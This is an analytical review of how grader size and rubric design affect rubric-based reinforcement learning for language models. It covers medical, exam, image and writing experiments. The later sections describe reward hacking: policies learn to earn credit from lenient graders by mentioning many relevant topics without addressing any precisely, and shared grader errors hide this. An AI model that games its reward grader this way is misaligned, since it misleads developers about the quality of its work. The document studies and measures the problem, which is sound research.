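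For example, suppose graders' errors have a standard deviation of 0.06. If the answers' true marks have a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is 0.0484/(0.0484 + 0.0036), or 0.93. If the answers are closer in quality, and their true marks have a standard deviation of 0.04, the ICC falls to 0.31, even though the graders are just as accurate.

The same effect appears in Lin's data. On six questions for which the examiners had published no criteria, most of them free writing, the ICC was only 0.466. The graders disagreed about as much as on most other questions, but they gave all six answers nearly the same mark. Essays received almost identical marks even with a rubric of 26 levels. Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders could not judge prose. Either way, a policy would learn little from such marks, and dividing by their small standard deviation would amplify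 the noise.

Within these limits, a stronger grader made no visible difference. Raising Luna's effort from low to high increased its exam score from 0.790 to 0.934 but changed the average mark it gave as a grader by only 0.001. Sonnet's exam score did not depend on effort, so this comparison comes from one model. The frontier graders differed from the consensus of the cheap graders by 0.030 to 0.039 per answer, while each cheap grader differed from the consensus of the other cheap graders by 0.023 to 0.042. The ICC was 0.913 between the two cheapest graders and 0.813 between the two most expensive.

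Higher effort did make the graders more consistent. When Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, its marks had a standard deviation of 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. The extra variation at low effort hardly matters for an exam result that averages many questions, but in training it would add noise to every group of answers, and a developer might need more training steps to make up for it.

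### What the official answer replaces

Lin then had the six cheap graders re-mark the same answers to 12 questions with detailed criteria, this time giving them the official answer but not the criteria. The results barely changed. The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, and average marks rose by only 0.016.

When Lin removed the official answer as well, the ICC fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 0.074. The graders' reasoning effort also began to matter again. Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. The graders still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a maths question and one civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves, but on questions where they would have needed to look the answer up, the spread of marks fell to about a third of its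 previous size.

This supports the explanation that a grader without the official answer has to answer the question itself. But Lin never tested the criteria without the official answer, which is the usual arrangement in rubric-based training. The experiment shows that an official answer can be enough, but criteria may still be useful, since they can contain the answer too, as the bicarbonate rubric does. The sample is also small. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, and the figures for the spread of marks come from five questions.

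*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns the explanation into a model for questions with a single right answer and no rubric. The grader privately solves the question, gets it right with probability $c$, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If there are $k$ possible answers and the grader's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) = c, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

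Under Gupta and Joshi's rule, the difference between these two probabilities is the share of the training signal that remains after random errors. With four possible answers, a grader that solves 90% of the questions keeps 87% of the signal, and one that solves 40% keeps only 20%. Giving the grader the right answer makes $c$ irrelevant, because the grader then only has to recognise whether two answers match.

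Real small graders behave worse than this model predicts. With free-form answers $k$ is very large, so the model predicts that a grader that cannot solve the question will reject almost everything. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested graders on calculations about perovskite solar cells, for which a program had computed the right answers. Without the answer key, Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of wrong answers and Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7%. Their kappas were little better than chance, at 0.112 for the 8B model and 0.087 for the 14B model.

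These graders seem to accept answers they cannot check. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a milder form of this in 12 graders that rated answers without a reference. Preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Such leniency is worse for training than excessive strictness, because a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts.

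Criteria matter more outside exams. *RAVEL* (2026) measured how often a grader's preferences between pieces of writing matched people's. When the task was to write a whole text, agreement was 92% with both a rubric and a reference text, 72% without the rubric and 56% without the reference. The reference again mattered most, but removing the rubric lowered agreement by 20 points, whereas removing the criteria did no harm in Lin's exam. In the training runs by Gunjal and colleagues, too, a rubric written from a reference answer worked better than the reference answer itself. Unlike an exam question, which usually has one official answer, a good piece of writing or medical advice can take many forms, and the criteria indicate which features of the reference are essential.

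### Rubrics that learn to suit a small grader

Most of these results concern grading alone. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested grader size in training, with rubrics that adapted to the grader. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer prompts and to write rubrics for them, while a second Qwen3 model with fixed weights graded the answers. The rubric writer earned a reward when its rubric led the grader to score a better answer well above a worse one. They needed no human labels for this, because they treated the policy's current answers as better than its earlier ones.

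Training made the rubrics more like answer keys. One prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the rubric writer produced five criteria of equal weight, such as whether the answer "correctly uses a method to find the maximum area", which a grader needs some mathematics to apply. After training, 80% of the weight was on a criterion that gives the right answer, 144. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria that contain a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

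Li and colleagues repeated the training with graders of five sizes. In the table, grader accuracy is the share of RewardBench 2 test items on which the grader picked the best answer using the learned rubrics. Most items offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. The last column is the trained policy's average score over 12 benchmarks.

| Grader parameters | Grader accuracy (%) | Policy score (%) |
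|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1 | 67.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| 4 billion | 61.6 | 66.5 |
| 8 billion | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| 14 billion | 67.6 | 69.0 |

Grader accuracy roughly tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but policy scores showed no trend with grader size. Li and colleagues conclude that a 1.7-billion-parameter grader is enough because the rubric's content determines the quality of the reward.

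The table is good evidence that a grader's accuracy on fixed answers can fail to predict the policy's score, but weaker evidence that small graders are enough for open-ended tasks. The smallest grader did no better than guessing, yet its policy finished within 1.5 points of the best, so the benchmarks may be insensitive to the quality of the reward unless it is actively harmful. One learned reward model was harmful, producing a policy that scored only 59.7% even though the reward model itself scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2. Most of the 12 benchmarks also test maths, code, knowledge or reasoning with checkable answers, and only one tests open-ended writing.

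Small graders also remained less accurate than large ones when they used the learned rubrics. The rubrics raised the 1.7-billion-parameter grader's accuracy from 26.2% to 46.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 39.7% to 62.4%, so the gap between the two widened by about 3 percentage points. Mistral-7B, from another developer, became slightly less accurate with the rubrics. A grader evidently needs some skill to use a good rubric, and Gunjal and colleagues' finding that the smallest graders benefit most does not hold everywhere.

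Making criteria easy to check also has drawbacks. For a writing task with strict formatting rules, the learned rubric gave 80% of the weight to structure and keywords and only 20% to content. The "144" in the maths rubric came from the same 8-billion-parameter model that was being trained to answer the questions. If that model gets a problem wrong, it may write the wrong answer into the rubric, and even a perfect grader would then reward the mistake. The detailed rubric therefore shifts the need for capability from the grader to the rubric writer.

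### Cheap and expensive graders make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison suggests that a larger grader often can't supply needed information that a rubric leaves out. They compared Jev, the cheap decision model, with each of the three low-priced language models on all nine sets of human labels, for 27 comparisons in total. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. In eight more, any difference was reliably within 5 points, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

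The kind of rubric mattered more than the grader. In one dataset, people labeled students' answers to chemistry questions using a separate checklist of facts for each question. All the graders matched these labels fairly well, and the two cheap decision models did best. Jev agreed with the human labels on 81.0% of criteria, Perplexity's Decider on 80.3%, and the three language models on 76.1% to 79.2%.

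Another set contains essays by people learning English, which human raters scored at five levels on general qualities such as grammar. Jev chose the same level as the human raters in only 13.4% of these verdicts, and the three language models did so in 14.1% to 29.8%. A single human rater matched the average of the others 51.4% of the time. Jev and the language models were far too strict, and each put at most 4.2% of the verdicts in the top two levels, compared with 36.3% for the human raters. The essays were graded using only general descriptions of each level, whereas the chemistry questions came with lists of facts.

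The Decider reached 51.0% on the essays in its best configuration, close to the human figure. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain its success. A larger or more expensive model is unlikely to be the reason, since the Decider costs even less to run than Jev.

More expensive models corrected few of the shared mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 items that Jev got wrong with the most confidence and gave them to a more expensive model from each of the three vendors. These models cost 67 to 984 times as much as Jev, but they repeated its wrong answer 94.8% of the time, compared with the 52.0% expected if their errors were independent. More reasoning did not help the cheaper models either. At high effort, they repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors.

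Some of these "errors" may be disputes about the human label, since several people had rated 72 of the 84 items and disagreed among themselves on 62 of those. Two of the three expensive models were also older than the cheap models from the same vendor, and Rao and Callison-Burch did not test any vendor's flagship. The overlap is still large enough to affect how a developer might combine graders. One way is to accept the cheap grader's verdict when it is confident and send the remaining cases to an expensive grader. With Jev as the cheap grader, this mostly saved money and never beat the best single grader by more than 1.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen after the fact.

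Shared errors also make reward hacking harder to detect. If the training grader and the reference grader credit the same bad answers, both scores rise and nothing looks wrong. Only human raters or an independent test would reveal the problem.

### How small is too small

The graders in the exam experiment are "cheap" only by 2026 standards. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79% on the exam at low effort and 93% at high effort, so it could answer most of the questions without help. It is far more capable than the graders Gunjal and colleagues used in 2025, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini. Testing whether a rubric can replace missing knowledge requires graders that lack that knowledge. Lin acknowledges that the experiment sets no lower limit on grader capability.

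Results from smaller models suggest that the limit depends on the model's training as well as its size. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), the average rating error of Qwen3.5-2B was 0.082 points larger than GPT-5's, while that of Llama-3.2-1B was 0.570 points larger. The type of criterion also matters. In *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026), small graders were most reliable on structured criteria that they could check against evidence in the report. They sometimes failed to use background information about the assignment that was in the prompt.

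No human marked the answers in Lin's experiment either. The blank and official sheets show that the graders could recognise worthless and perfect answers, but most answers in training fall somewhere in between. Agreement among graders is weak evidence that they score these answers correctly, because graders can share mistakes, as they did in Rao and Callison-Burch's data. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

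The most serious gap concerns answers from a policy that has learned to exploit the grader. Lin found no sign that graders favoured long answers, since Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's and earned about the same marks. But neither model had been rewarded for length, or for anything else these graders might overvalue. Even with the correct answer to compare against, the fine-tuned maths grader in Huang and colleagues' experiment learned to accept a lone "{". Mahmoud and colleagues found that their policy learned to exploit a weak grader despite detailed medical rubrics.

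## Five graders used to train the same medical model

In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grader size directly by keeping the policy, prompts and rubrics the same and changing only the training grader. They compared five graders, the smallest of which was the policy's own starting model. Their method, RuscaRL, shows part of the rubric to the policy while it writes practice answers. Each answer in a group gets a different share of the rubric, and RuscaRL withdraws this help about a fifth of the way through training. The grader judges each answer one criterion at a time, and the training algorithm is GRPO.

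Zhou and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 4,500 of the 5,000 HealthBench conversations. They tested it on the other 500 (HealthBench-500) and on LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark not used in training. They also compared each grader's verdicts with those of human experts on 940 criteria.

| Training grader | Cohen's kappa | F1 | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
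| None (before training) | – | – | 23.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.81 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 0.90 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

### A small grader goes a long way

Training with the 7-billion-parameter grader raised the model's HealthBench-500 score by 21.9 points, 66% of the 33.2 points gained with the largest grader. In effect, the model almost doubled its score by grading its own answers against a rubric. Training with the same grader produced a smaller share of the possible gain on LLMEval-Med, 8.6 of 17.8 points, or 48%.

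RuscaRL may make weak graders look more effective than they are. Early in training, the answers the model writes while shown most of the rubric should usually be the best in their group, and even a weak grader can pick them out. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the comparison without showing the model the rubric, so the smallest grader might work less well in ordinary rubric-based training.

Increasing the grader's size beyond 32 billion parameters barely improved the trained policy. Qwen3-235B is about seven times as large as Qwen3-32B, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.2 points higher on HealthBench-500 and 0.5 points higher on LLMEval-Med. Scores levelled off near 56.6 on HealthBench-500, above GPT-4.1's own score of 47.9. A stronger policy trained with the same method and the 32-billion-parameter grader reached 61.1, so the plateau probably reflects how much the original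 policy can learn from these prompts rather than a limit of the test. A stronger policy might benefit more from the largest grader, but Zhou and colleagues did not try that combination.

The best and worst policies are 11.3 points apart, about four times the spread Gunjal and colleagues found with their four graders. One possible reason is that the five graders here judged each criterion separately instead of giving one overall rating.

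### Equal agreement with experts, unequal policies

Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B agree with the experts equally well, with a kappa of 0.74, and the smaller Qwen model has the higher F1. But the policy trained with Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 48.9 and the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.6, a 7.7-point difference that the graders' agreement with the experts would not have predicted.

Zhou and colleagues present Qwen3-30B-A3B as a faster substitute for Qwen3-32B. It cut the grading time per training step from 60 seconds to 18, but the trained model's score fell from 56.4 to 48.9. This loss, which they call "slight", was 7.5 of the 33.0 points that training had gained, or 23%. On LLMEval-Med, the loss was 4.4 of 17.3 points, or 25%.

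In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues also used ordinary rubric-based training, without showing the policy any of the rubric, and it scored 52.0 on HealthBench-500. On that test, switching to the faster grader therefore lowered the score by more than their new method had raised it. On LLMEval-Med, the method added 8.8 points, more than the switch took away. When they trained a policy with half the rubric criteria deleted at random, the HealthBench-500 score fell to 48.1, a loss about as large as the "slight" one from switching to the faster grader.

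The reliability of the gap depends on the final scoring and the number of training runs. GPT-4.1, which was not one of the five training graders, scored the answers on both tests, so no policy had the advantage of being tested by its own training grader. But GPT-4.1 used the same grading prompt as the training graders, and the HealthBench-500 rubrics are of the same kind as those used in training. A policy that had learned to satisfy the wording of such criteria could score well without giving better advice. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the policy trained with Qwen3-32B improved only from 61.8 to 63.5.

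The number of training runs is less clear. Zhou and colleagues say they average three runs for every benchmark, and elsewhere they give a standard deviation of 0.4 for the policy trained with Qwen3-32B. They give a similar figure, 0.3, for the model before any training, so the "runs" may be repeated tests of one trained model. In that case, the standard deviation would not measure how much the result would change if they trained again.

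The table offers some indirect evidence about how much results vary between training runs. The policies trained separately with the three best graders finished within 0.2 points of one another on HealthBench-500, which would be surprising if repeated runs gave very different results. Ordinary noise therefore probably doesn't explain the low score with Qwen3-30B-A3B, although a single failed run still could.

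With 940 criteria, sampling error alone can shift each kappa by about 0.04 in either direction. The test clearly separates the 7-billion-parameter grader from the other four but can hardly rank those four.

Total size does not explain the gap either, since Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of them. This difference does not explain the results on its own, because GPT-OSS-120B uses only about 5 billion. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model, however, which may make up for the smaller number.

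A more general explanation is that a grader can agree with experts on most criteria and still be poor at separating eight similar answers to one prompt, which is what GRPO needs. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Its 1.7-billion-parameter probe, a classifier that reads a grader's internal activations, trained a better policy than two larger and slightly more accurate probes, possibly because the larger ones gave many answers the same high reward. Another possibility is that the policy exploited grader errors that are rare in the 940 test verdicts. Zhou and colleagues would need to report how each grader scored the policy's answers throughout training to tell these explanations apart.

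### Vision graders for an image generator

Grader size mattered more in a test on images. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that generates pictures from text prompts. For each prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote ten criteria, such as whether the picture shows exactly one white cat. A grader that can read images then answered yes or no to each criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

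Feng and colleagues compared o4-mini as a grader with three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images. They trained an image generator built on Phi3, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, and tested it on GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures with an object detector, so none of the graders took part in the final scoring. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed.

| Training grader | Counting | Colour | Position | Matching colours to objects | Overall |
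|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.6 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.6 | 94.4 | 78.8 | 64.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.3 | 94.2 | 74.3 | 69.3 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56.9 | 91.5 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 81.2 |
| o4-mini | 61.3 | 94.2 | 82.8 | 76.5 | 84.7 |

The overall score also includes two easier categories, pictures of one object and of two, which the generator mostly got right before training.

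The smallest grader produced a third of o4-mini's overall gain, while the 7-billion-parameter grader produced 40% and the 32-billion-parameter grader 59%. Feng and colleagues note that the smallest grader was still useful for colour and position. It produced 63% of o4-mini's gain on position and slightly more than o4-mini's gain on colour, where the generator had little left to learn.

Training with the smallest grader did not improve counting. The generator drew the right number of objects in 45.6% of pictures both before and after. The score then rose with each step up in grader size, reaching 61.3%. Each counting score comes from 320 pictures and is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, much less than the total rise. Position scores did not consistently rise with grader size, and the 3-billion-parameter grader's lead over the 7-billion-parameter one may be chance.

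A detailed rubric could not make up for the small grader's weakness here. The criterion gives the correct number, as a medical criterion may give the correct dose, but the grader still has to count what is in the picture. Rubrics can supply knowledge the grader lacks, but they help much less when it cannot see the evidence properly.

These results also show no plateau. Going from 3 to 32 billion parameters added 2.2 points overall, and switching from the 32-billion-parameter grader to o4-mini added another 3.5. The second gain can't be attributed to size alone, because o4-mini comes from a different developer, which has not published its parameter count. o4-mini also generated the criteria, so it may have applied them better than the Qwen models did. Feng and colleagues credit its reasoning, its ability to follow instructions and its fit with their rubrics.

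A weak grader can make rubrics a worse choice than a simpler reward. Feng and colleagues trained the same generator with CLIPScore, which uses an older network to measure how well a picture matches its caption. The resulting policy scored 80.9% overall. The policies trained with the two smaller rubric graders scored lower, and the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter grader scored only 0.3 points higher.

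A policy that starts out poor may also need a better grader than one that is already competent. o4-mini's verdicts matched people's in 94.8% of the cases checked, but it miscounted objects in confused pictures, such as ones with overlapping zebras or tangled bicycles. When Feng and colleagues used it to train a much weaker generator, the overall score rose from 52.4% to 60.1%, but counting did not improve (25.0% before and 24.7% after). They attribute this to the miscounts, which became rare when the generator drew clearer pictures.

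*RewardDance* (2025) reports a similar benefit from larger reward models, though its models score generated images without a list of yes-or-no criteria. As the reward models grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters, the images got better and reward hacking decreased.

### Text graders that made no difference

Two other comparisons on text found no benefit from a larger grader. In one, the *EvoLM* experiment, Li and colleagues also trained a policy with a 32-billion-parameter grader. It scored 67.7%, while the best policy, trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter grader, scored 69.3%. They suggest that large graders handle vague criteria so well that training puts less pressure on the rubric writer to make them precise. Because the rubrics adapted to each grader, the experiment does not isolate the grader's effect.

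The small grader's lead also comes entirely from two coding benchmarks. On those, the six policies averaged between 65% and 77%, and their ranking did not follow grader size. On the other ten, the averages were between 66.7% and 67.9%, and the policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter grader narrowly came first.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*QUBRIC*, 2026) ran a more controlled test by keeping the prompts and rubrics fixed. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with three graders and tested it on the hard prompts and creative writing in ArenaHard, a general benchmark, and on PLawBench, which tests Chinese legal reasoning.

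| Training grader | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy trained with the smallest grader came first on two of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge in the final evaluation, which should have favoured the policy trained with its grades, but that policy came last or joint last on all three. The differences between policies and the gains from training are both small, so this experiment could easily miss a modest benefit from a better grader. It also included no grader below 32 billion parameters, the size at which the medical results had already levelled off.

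Zhang and colleagues designed their rubrics so that grading needs little judgment. They prefer a criterion such as "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" to one that requires a scientifically accurate explanation, because with the second the grader would have to decide what is accurate. They compared graders on 5,386 criteria, all but 59 of which were explicit in this way. They conclude that a grader's reliable use of the rubric matters more than its general capability, but this may hold only for rubrics this explicit.

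Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made opposite kinds of mistakes as graders. On 100 verdicts checked by people, Qwen3-235B wrongly credited 16 criteria and wrongly rejected one, while Claude wrongly credited one and wrongly rejected 18. They still trained similar policies, perhaps because GRPO cancels out uniform leniency or strictness. Claude also gave higher rewards to longer answers. This bias did affect its policy, whose answers hit the length limit more often at test time.

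## A weak and a strong grader followed through training

A policy's final score doesn't show whether the policy exploited its grader, so researchers have to grade its answers throughout training with a second, better grader that plays no part in the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) did this with one weak and one strong training grader. The strong grader prevented most of the exploitation, but when frontier models judged without the rubric, they still tended to prefer the untrained model's answers.

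Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using each grader once on medical prompts and once on science prompts, with the same GRPO settings throughout. The prompts and rubrics came from RubricHub, a public dataset of rubrics written by language models, with about 26 criteria per medical prompt. At regular checkpoints, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same grading prompt as the training grader. In the panel's reward, a criterion counts as met only if all three models accept it.

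### Choosing the two graders

To choose the training graders, Mahmoud and colleagues had seven candidates grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table compares the candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote, as percentages of all verdicts.

| Candidate | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
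|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

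The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Each of the three panel members agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

The false positive rates are higher when measured as a share of unmet criteria, the only ones a grader can wrongly credit. The untrained policy's medical answers earned about 29% of the rubric weight, which suggests that roughly 71% of the criteria were unmet. On that estimate, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 7% of the unmet criteria, GPT-4o-mini 15% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 52%. Marking every criterion "not met" would have matched the panel more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did.

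This result is surprising because Zhou and colleagues found that a model also named Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with medical experts as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, with a kappa of 0.74. One likely reason is that the two groups used different versions. Zhou and colleagues used a revision labelled 2507, while Mahmoud and colleagues give only the general name, which may mean the original release. Versions of this model can differ greatly. In *ProfBench*, the version that reasons before answering scored 34 points lower than the one that answers immediately. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later model of similar size, does much better. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate graders with three frontier models on 40 medical answers. On rubric verdicts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a correlation of 0.72 with the frontier models, against 0.61 for GPT-OSS-120B.

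The grading prompt may also matter. Zhou and colleagues sent the grader one criterion per call, while Mahmoud and colleagues sent the whole rubric at once. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods on HealthBench answers, with at most ten criteria per rubric. Switching between them changed 18% of Qwen3-8B's verdicts and 11% of Qwen3-32B's, although both models gave almost identical verdicts when they graded twice with the same prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) that grading all criteria together makes a small grader more permissive, which is consistent with Qwen3-30B-A3B's many false positives.

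Some graders are less sensitive. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated a check against medical experts with one criterion per call, the results for their two training graders and the panel changed by less than 1.5 points. Peng and colleagues also found only small and mixed effects on research reports, though they consider single-criterion calls safer when the budget allows. A changed prompt alone is therefore unlikely to produce false positives on 37% of all verdicts, and the model version probably explains much of the difference.

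### The exploitation rate

Between one checkpoint and the next, the training grader starts to credit some criteria that it had previously marked as not met. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the training grader credited 8 of 20 criteria at step 100. At step 150 it credits the same 8 and another 5, but all three panel models reject 2 of the 5. The exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. The policy now receives reward for five more criteria, but at most three of them reflect a better answer.

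With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

The starting levels are not evidence of hacking, because any imperfect grader sometimes credits a new answer by mistake, even if the policy has learned nothing about the grader's weaknesses. The science policy improved for 250 steps although well over half of its new credits were wrong from the start. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of criteria that the training grader credits and a stronger grader rejects. It looks for a gap between the two graders that grows during training rather than a constant one.

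Even a rising rate can be misleading, because its denominator shrinks when the policy runs out of real improvements. Suppose a grader wrongly credits four new criteria between each checkpoint and the next. If the policy also actually meets six new criteria, the rate is 4/10, or 40%. If it later meets only two, the rate is 4/6, or 67%, though the grader makes no more mistakes than before. This may explain some of the rise in medicine. Determining whether the policy was also learning to exploit its grader requires checking how the quality of its answers changed.

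### Quality under the two graders

With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, the panel's reward rose from 24.6% before training to 37.9% at step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. The training reward kept climbing and peaked much later. In science, the panel's reward rose from 30.2% to 35.7% at step 250 and ended at 35.3%, which is closer to a plateau than a decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the two medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against rubrics written by physicians. Neither the grader nor these rubrics had been used in training. The table gives the scores in percent.

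| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader kept improving until step 350 and lost almost nothing afterwards. Stopping the weak-grader run at its peak would have avoided the later loss, but its gain at that point was still only three-quarters of the best gain with the strong grader.

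Random grading errors alone would not produce this decline. Under Gupta and Joshi's rule, errors at the rates estimated above would leave about 62% of the training signal with GPT-4o-mini and 82% with GPT-OSS-120B, so the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini should have learned more slowly but not gotten worse. Overtraining on the same prompts is also an unlikely cause, since the policy with the strong grader trained on them for just as long. More likely, the policy with the weak grader learned to reliably trigger errors in GPT-4o-mini's grading.

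Training with the weak grader still raised the policy's HealthBench score by 6.3 points after 450 steps, 62% of the gain with the strong grader. The two policies were only about a point apart for the first 200 steps, so a short training run would have shown little difference between the graders.

Short runs or small policies may partly explain why Zhang, Li and colleagues found smaller differences. They trained policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, then scored the results with GPT-OSS-120B. For the newer policy, Qwen3-1.7B, the choice of grader changed the score by less than one percentage point on all four tests. The older policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 1.2 to 3.2 points higher when trained with GPT-OSS-20B than with Qwen2.5-3B.

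The order of a grader's output could matter as much as the grader's size. On one science test, the older policy scored 30.2% when the 3-billion-parameter grader explained each criterion before giving its verdict, and 34.6% when it gave the verdict first. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the policy scored 33.4%. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak grader's faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

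A larger policy did not avoid the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. In all three runs, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies received higher rewards from the panel, but a similar share of their new credits was wrong. The 32-billion-parameter policy reached its highest panel reward at its last checkpoint, step 400, so answers can improve while the exploitation rate rises, at least for a while.

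Each setting had only one training run, so the published confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. The exploitation rate rose in both subjects and with all three policy sizes, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The four-point HealthBench difference between the graders, however, comes from a single pair of runs.

The comparison does not isolate parameter count either, because GPT-OSS-120B is newer than GPT-4o-mini and reasons before it answers. The most useful additional run for developers would use GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, since it has about a sixth of GPT-OSS-120B's parameters and agreed with the panel almost as often.

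### Three kinds of mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at why the graders credited criteria that the panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training grader's explanation and the panel's three objections. Without mentioning the subject matter, it then described in one sentence which requirement the grader had failed to enforce. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted the sentences into categories.

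One medical criterion can illustrate all three main types. It requires the answer to explain that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

- **Partial satisfaction.** The answer compares plasma and red cells but never mentions dilution. The grader credits the criterion after finding only one of its parts. In other cases, the criterion asks for three items and the answer gives two.
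- **Implicit content treated as explicit.** The answer calls mild anaemia normal in pregnancy, and the grader fills in the reason itself. The grader may also credit a recommendation that lacks the explanation the criterion asks for.
- **Imprecise matching.** The answer says that blood volume rises in pregnancy. This is true and on the right topic, but it is a different claim.

The three types of mistake occurred in nearly equal proportions for both graders. GPT-OSS-120B therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but fewer of them. In all three, the grader gives the answer the benefit of the doubt, and a policy can exploit this by mentioning many relevant topics without addressing any precisely.

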